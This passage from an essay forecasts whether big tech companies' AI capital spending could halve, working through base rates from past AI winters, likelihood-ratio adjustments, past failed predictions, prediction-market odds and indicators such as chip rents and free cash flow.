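Birkinshaw (2026), in *The 2026 business forecast*, puts the four companies' 2025 spending at around $400 billion, so a halving would return them to slightly below that level. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and after that peak even a fall to $500 billion would count as a collapse.

Adding up spending over four quarters prevents one weak quarter from counting as a collapse, but it also delays detection of a real one. Suppose the companies spend $250 billion a quarter and then suddenly cut to $100 billion. Their yearly total falls from $1 trillion to $850 billion after one quarter, $700 billion after two, $550 billion after three and $400 billion after four. The cut would not count as a collapse until a full year later.

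Leases can distort capital expenditure figures. Amazon's $78.7 billion for the third quarter includes finance leases, under which it gets equipment now and pays for it over time, but its $220 billion forecast for the year covers only cash spending. Meta owns 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they open. If a company rents what it used to buy, its capital expenditure falls even if just as much is being built. A forecaster should therefore include finance leases in every figure and check whether a fall only reflects a switch to renting.

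A law that limited AI development, or an agreement among developers to slow down, could also halve spending. That is a different event because it could happen while customers and investors still wanted more AI, and the 1980s offer no example of it. Fitzgerald's $1 trillion forecast excludes a serious "pacing" of the market. The risk is already affecting share prices. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, reports that technology shares fell sharply because of worries about slower data centre spending after the US midterm elections.

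The simplest approach is to forecast the two events separately and combine them. If the chance of a market collapse is 30 per cent and the chance of a legal or deliberate halving is 10 per cent (an invented figure), the chance that spending halves for either reason is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 per cent. Some cases will be mixed, so the forecaster needs a rule in advance for classifying them. For example, a fall could count as a market collapse if spending had dropped by a quarter before the law took effect.

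### Counting collapses and years

The calculation has two steps:

yearly rate = (collapses + 0.5) ÷ years observed

chance within five years = 1 − exp(−5 × yearly rate)

The extra half is a standard statistical correction for small samples. Without it, a record with no collapses would imply that a collapse was impossible. The second formula converts a yearly rate into a chance over several years. Multiplying the rate by five would overstate the chance, because it would count the risk of collapse even in years after the boom had already collapsed.

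Suppose a forecaster counts only boom years. The 1980s boom lasted seven years, from the first companies in 1980 to the first bankruptcy in 1987. If the present boom began with AlexNet in 2012, it has lasted 14 years without a collapse. That makes one collapse in 21 years:

1. (1 + 0.5) ÷ 21 = 0.071, or about 7 per cent a year.
2. 5 × 0.071 = 0.357.
3. exp(−0.357) = 0.70, the chance of getting through five years without a collapse.
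4. 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, or 30 per cent.

The table applies the same steps to four counts. The last column leaves out the extra half, which affects the result most when there are few years to count.

| What the forecaster counts | Collapses | Years | Yearly rate | Five-year chance | Without the extra half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years since the field began in 1956 | 1 | 70 | 2.1% | 10% | 7% |
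| The same, with the disputed winter of the 1970s | 2 | 70 | 3.6% | 16% | 13% |
| Boom years: 1980–87 and since 2012 | 1 | 21 | 7.1% | 30% | 21% |
| Boom years: 1980–87 and since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | 1 | 11 | 13.6% | 49% | 37% |

The estimates differ almost entirely because of definitions. The 70-year counts include decades in which there was no boom to collapse, which lowers their estimates. Starting the present boom in 2022 instead of 2012 raises the estimate from 30 to 49 per cent only because it drops ten years without a collapse. The 2012 start is better because companies were already investing heavily in neural networks before ChatGPT, and leaving out those years biases the estimate upward.

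The definition of a collapse matters just as much. The best evidence on the 1980s suggests that software and services sales stagnated and only Lisp machine sales halved. If the 1980s therefore fall short of the 50 per cent threshold, there were no collapses in 21 boom years, and the five-year chance of one is 11 per cent. Corporate AI investment fell by 49 per cent in 2015. Counting both that fall and the 1980s as collapses would raise the chance to 45 per cent.

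Even with the definitions settled, a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. For one collapse in 21 years, the method behind the extra half gives a 90 per cent range of about 4 to 61 per cent for the five-year chance. The 30 per cent is a reasonable middle value, but the record would not be surprising if the true figure were 15 or 60 per cent.

A forecaster could also count booms instead of years. Freitas-Groff uses the matching correction for that case, (events + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1). One collapse in one completed boom then gives 75 per cent, which is more believable than the uncorrected 100 per cent. This is the chance that a boom ever ends in collapse. At 7.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of a collapse would reach 75 per cent after about 19 years, so the two estimates are compatible.

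All these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. But it may rise as a boom ages and companies borrow more, which would make the quiet years since 2012 less reassuring than they appear.

### Adjusting for what is different today

The base rate doesn't include evidence specific to today's AI companies. To add that evidence, the forecaster needs a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears in booms that collapse divided by how often it appears in booms that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that strong demand from paying customers appears in 40 per cent of booms that collapse and 80 per cent of booms that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5.

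The ratio applies to odds, not directly to probabilities:

1. A 30 per cent chance is odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
2. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.21.
3. Converting back, 0.21 ÷ 1.21 = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

If the evidence were twice as likely in booms that collapse as in booms that don't, the odds would double and the chance of collapse would rise to 46 per cent. Starting from the 21 per cent in the table's last column, halving the odds gives 12 per cent and doubling them gives 35 per cent.

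A difference between the two periods is useful only if it helps distinguish booms that collapse from booms that don't. Sales growth was little help in identifying the crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, so its likelihood ratio in a forecast about share prices is close to 1. A ratio of 0.5 is defensible in a forecast about capital expenditure, which customers' payments help to fund, though it may give sales growth too much weight.

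The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence several times. An optimist might cite rising revenue, full data centres, old chips that rent for more than they did a year ago, and subscribers who keep paying, but all four are signs of strong demand. Suppose each sign appears in 90 per cent of booms with strong demand and 30 per cent of other booms. Using the earlier figures for how common strong demand is, any one sign appears in 78 per cent of booms that survive and 54 per cent of those that collapse, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.69 for collapse.

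The four signs appear together in 53 per cent of booms that survive and 27 per cent of those that collapse, so their joint ratio is 0.51, which cuts the chance of collapse from 30 to 18 per cent. Multiplying the four individual ratios of 0.69 would give 0.23 and a chance of 9 per cent, which is too low because all four signs are evidence only about demand. Adding more signs would hardly change the result, since even certainty that demand is strong would lower the ratio only to 0.5.

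Pessimists can make the same mistake with evidence about funding. Companies are borrowing more, selling more shares and keeping less cash, all because they are spending faster than they earn, so a forecaster might give the three signs a single likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying that by the 0.5 for demand gives 0.75, which lowers the probability from 30 to 24 per cent. The same adjustment lowers the smallest figure in the table's main column from 10 to 8 per cent and the largest from 49 to 42. The choice of which years to count therefore affects the answer more than these adjustments do.

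### Earlier predictions of a winter

People have been predicting another AI winter for most of the present boom. In June 2018, Anthony (2018) tried to make the idea measurable by asking forecasters on the site Metaculus, in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, to predict the value of a purpose-built index at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters settled on −0.632, fairly close to the result of −0.5. But a score on an index built for one question is hard to compare with anything else, which is a good reason to forecast a figure that companies publish.

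By 2023 people were arguing about whether progress had slowed. One forum commenter thought a winter plausible because GPT-4 had arrived nearly three years after GPT-3, while GPT-3 had come only about a year after GPT-2. Another replied that OpenAI had found its models undertrained for their size and had switched to refining them. Progress soon sped up again, as it did after William Eden's thread that year. A third commenter expected yearly AI investment to exceed $1 trillion by 2030 if human-level AI arrived this decade. That forecast now looks too slow. The research firm TrendForce estimates that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

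In August 2024 Remmelt thought spending of $600 billion a year could not last, but four companies will together spend more than that this year. He will almost certainly lose his bet with Marcus Abramovitch, which runs to the end of 2026. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter was more than 12 times the threshold they set. The bet's odds implied a 16.7 per cent chance of a crash, so it looked good on Remmelt's first estimate but bad on his revised one.

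Talk of an AI winter returned in autumn 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) links the wave of stories about it to the MIT study of failed AI pilots. Fortune described start-ups facing tougher investors, corporate projects stuck in "pilot purgatory" and computing costs that shut out competitors. Several forecasters then made predictions for 2026 that are specific enough to check.

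| Forecaster | Prediction | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BCA Research | The S&P 500 share index ends 2026 at 5,280, down 23%, and technology firms begin to pause AI spending | The index was at about 7,824 in October, and spending was up 84% in a year |
| Birkinshaw | 2025 was the peak of the AI boom | The four companies expect to spend about 80% more in 2026 |
| Yoon | A correction in 2026 slows data centres but brings no AI winter | Technology shares fell in the autumn, but spending on data centres was still rising |
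| Capital Economics | The AI rally lasts through 2026, with a correction in 2027 | Right until the autumn |

The investment research firm BCA Research (2025) wrote its December 2025 outlook as if looking back from the end of 2026, and reported an imaginary 52 per cent return from betting against technology shares. In *2026 Predictions*, Yoon argued that a correction would slow data centre construction, but that data centres were not the main limit on the most advanced research. Capital Economics expected share prices eventually to become too high to last.

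Most of these predictions treated customers' doubts as a sign that spending would soon fall, and missed how long the biggest companies could keep spending without satisfied customers. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* relied on an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 and fall $800 billion short. Even if Bain is right, a shortfall in 2030 need not stop a company with plenty of cash from spending in 2026.

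The companies now have less spare cash. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. So an argument that failed in 2025 could succeed in 2027, when they will depend more on lenders and shareholders.

A few failed predictions do not prove that the risk is low. If the chance of a collapse were 25 per cent a year, four quiet years in a row would still happen about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent if the chance were 7 per cent a year. The quiet years from 2023 to 2026 therefore favour the lower rate by a little over two to one, which is useful but far from decisive evidence. A forecaster who has already counted those years in the base rate should not count them again.

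### Current forecasts

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly chances. If someone puts the chance of an event within n years at p, the equivalent yearly chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). The table includes older forecasts whose deadlines have not passed.

| Forecast | Event | Period | Stated chance | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, March 2023 | Yearly AI investment halves | 6.8 years | 5% | 0.8% |
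| Remmelt, March 2025 | Large falls in AI investment and share prices | 4.4 years | 70% | 24% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Newspapers declare an AI crash | 1.7 years | 39% | 25% |
| Polymarket, October 2026 | The AI bubble bursts | 82 days | 6% | 24% |
| One collapse in 21 boom years | An AI collapse | 5 years | 30% | 7% |

Polymarket is a prediction market where people bet real money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) presents that price as reassuring, but 6 per cent in less than 12 weeks is a high rate. The equivalent yearly chance is almost the same as on Manifold, where people bet with play money. If that rate continued for five years, the total chance would be about 75 per cent.

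These markets are mostly about share prices and headlines, which can change much faster than spending. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires at least three major financial news outlets to describe a sustained downturn as an AI crash or something equivalent. One way to qualify as sustained is for three leading AI companies to stay at least 30 per cent below their peak share prices for three months. Nvidia's shares have already fallen more than 30 per cent since October, while its customers' spending kept growing. If the chance of a crash in share prices over five years is 75 per cent, a 24 per cent chance of spending halving implies that about one such crash in three would cause spending to halve.

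Some of the highest current figures are estimates of a different probability, that a bubble already exists. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, interviewed Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, who puts the chance that the US stock market is already in an AI bubble at 70 per cent. Lamont looks for four signs: overvaluation, bubble beliefs, new money flowing in, and companies selling new shares. In January he thought there was no bubble because the fourth sign was missing. In the year to 12 November, US companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back.

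SpaceX's stock market debut accounts for $2.2 trillion of that, because Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value. Without it, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25 per cent of the market's value instead of 3.1 per cent. The seven largest technology companies issued a net $276 billion, so the rest of the market, excluding SpaceX, bought back more shares than it sold. Companies raising money for data centres would explain this pattern at least as well as executives selling because prices are too high, and Lamont says it could be both.

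Lamont would be more confident if Anthropic's stock market debut succeeded and about five smaller ones a week followed. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November. Fortune put the shares about 45 per cent above the offer price on 4 December. The debut looks like a success, although the shares had briefly fallen below the offer price.

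Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge give an even higher figure. They used language models to score about 468,000 articles on financial markets from 170 years of The Economist (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). Their index puts the chance of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97 per cent, compared with 94 per cent before the dot-com crash. But 97 per cent is the top of a range of estimates (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The economists also found that the press often "cries wolf". Frequent false alarms lower the likelihood ratio of any one alarm, and an index that detects bubbles doesn't give the date on which they end.

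In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected a spending cut, but that is not the probability of a cut. All of them would expect a cut if each put the chance at 55 per cent, and none would if each put it at 45 per cent. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share naming an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23 to 34 per cent in a month. That rise reflects mood, which can reverse as quickly.

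Expert panels are more optimistic, but their forecasts don't rule out a crash along the way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected private AI investment to grow from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Investment could rise to $400 billion, halve to $200 billion and recover to $260 billion, and the forecast would still be right. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a later forecast from the panel, in which the median expert expects the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. That forecast doesn't rule out a crash either, because capacity, like the stock of chips, can keep growing for years after spending falls.

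The panel also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, although that was only five problems out of 15. If the panel underestimated the technology, it may also have underestimated how long customers will keep paying for it.

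### Indicators worth tracking

A useful indicator behaves differently before a collapse than in a boom that continues. The best is spending, because every collapse includes a period in which companies spend less than they did a year earlier. If a third of the booms that survive also have such a dip, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1/3), or 3.

The ratios in the table are judgements of that kind, and the last column shows the result of applying each one separately to a starting chance of 30 per cent.

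| Indicator | Level in late 2026 | Change that should move a forecast | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four companies' capital expenditure | Up 84% in a year | Two quarters in a row below the same quarters a year earlier | 3 | 56% |
| Growth in AI infrastructure revenue | Needs to be 64% a year to cover planned data centres | Below 30% a year for two quarters | 2 | 46% |
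| Rent for an Nvidia H100 chip | $2.74 an hour in October | Below $1.72 for three months | 2 | 46% |
| Access to credit | Lenders still funding the buildout | A major AI company cancels projects because it cannot borrow | 2 | 46% |
| New share issues | Few small companies going public | Five stock market debuts a week, Lamont's test | 1.5 | 39% |
| The four companies' free cash flow | $62bn over four quarters | Below zero over four quarters | 1.25 | 35% |
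| One company's spending plan | Slightly lower at Microsoft | A cut of at least 10%, blamed on weak demand | 1.2 | 34% |

At a chip rent of $1.72, a $40,000 chip takes more than six years to pay for itself. Cheaper chips could also push rents that low while demand was growing, so a forecaster should check whether rents on the newest chips are falling too.

An announced cut by one company deserves little weight. Even if Google halved its planned $200 billion, the four companies' total would fall by only about 14 per cent. The reason for a cut matters more than the announcement. Microsoft has already lowered its plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, but it blamed late deliveries from suppliers, not a lack of customers.

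Credit may give an earlier warning than spending. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that in the same Bank of America survey, 38 per cent of respondents named the big cloud companies' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of private credit at 30 per cent. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Long commitments may keep spending up for a while even if credit tightens. Google alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. These contracts make spending less likely to halve suddenly, but they would make the cut more painful if companies were forced into it.

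A forecaster who raises the estimate when a warning sign appears must also lower it when the sign doesn't appear. Suppose spending falls year on year in 2027 in 60 per cent of the cases that end in collapse and 20 per cent of those that don't. If spending falls, the chance of collapse rises from 30 to 56 per cent. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 80, and the chance drops to 18 per cent.
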